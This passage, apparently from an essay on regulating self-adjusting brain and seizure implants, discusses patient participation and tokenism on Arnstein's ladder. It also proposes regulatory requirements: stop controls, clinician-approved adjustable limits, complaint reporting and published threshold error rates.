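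Their task force does not appear to exist in the form they proposed. The closest recent parallel is the neuroethics group of the International Brain Initiative, one of whose leaders, Joseph Fins, co-wrote the proposal. In July 2026, members of the initiative met other experts in Germany to turn principles on brain data into practical guidance. The initiative's *Operationalizing Responsible AI Processing of Brain Data* (2026) lists specialists in neuroscience, artificial intelligence, ethics, law and data governance among the participants, but does not mention patients. The meeting was also more about data than control. Andrew (2025) argues in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* that consulting patients can help reconcile competing values, and that without it nobody can tell whose interests are at stake.

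A global task force would be slow and could not know every device in detail. It would be more useful for setting the questions every regulator should ask than for answering them in a particular case.

#### When participation is a token

In 1969, the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of citizen participation on a ladder. She classed informing, consulting and placating citizens as tokenism, because citizens can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. By her standard, an advisory committee is at best near the middle of the ladder. The FDA says it generally follows its advisory committees' recommendations, but it isn't bound to, and it chooses the topics they discuss.

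Advice can be useful even when it is not binding, and there are good reasons to leave the final decision with an authority that is accountable for it. If a dozen patients could veto an implant, they would be deciding for thousands of others who had not chosen them and might disagree. People who can spend a day at a meeting may also be healthier, or better at speaking in public, than most people with the disease.

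Patient participation is tokenistic when it cannot change anything. For example, a company that consults patients only on the colour of the handset, after the device is finished, learns nothing about their views on control. A regulator can guard against this by consulting patients before the design is final, letting them add items to the agenda, and replying to each recommendation with written reasons. Outsiders could then count how often the advice changed a decision. The 2020 meeting led to more discussion of transparency, but there is little evidence so far that patient participation has changed who may stop or adjust an implant.

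### What a regulator could require

A stop control is the easiest requirement to justify. A regulator could expect every self-adjusting implant to let the patient suspend automatic control, unless the manufacturer shows that this would be dangerous. In that case, the manufacturer would explain who can stop the device, how quickly, and what treatment continues in the meantime. These are safety requirements, so regulators would need little or no new authority to impose them.

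Rules on patient-adjustable limits should be more flexible. A regulator should not require everyone to use them, because some patients should not have them and others do not want them. It could ask manufacturers to build in the option, leave it off by default, and let a patient's clinician turn it on within a range the clinician has approved. A company that omitted the option would have to give its reasons. Even if the regulator could not reject those reasons, publishing them would let patients and clinicians compare devices.

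A reporting system should cover unwelcome effects as well as faults. The manufacturer would name a contact, set a time for replying, and count complaints from patients whose devices had worked as specified. In the invented case of Martin, complaints about his walking could then have reached the people who held the data on his decreasing doses, and someone might have connected the two before he fell.

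The regulator could also require manufacturers to publish the error rates for each available threshold and explain what they counted as a true event. Clinicians would need this information to advise Tom and Leila properly.

The patient and clinician should continue to choose the threshold, the goal of treatment, the patient's own limits, and how much control she wants. A regulator may still remove an option that is worse for everyone, such as a threshold that misses nine seizures in ten and prevents no more false alarms than the high one. Among the remaining options, the regulator has no reason to prefer Tom's priorities to Leila's. If Leila later takes a job in which a seizure would be dangerous, her neurologist can switch her to the low threshold at the next visit, without waiting for new software or another approval.
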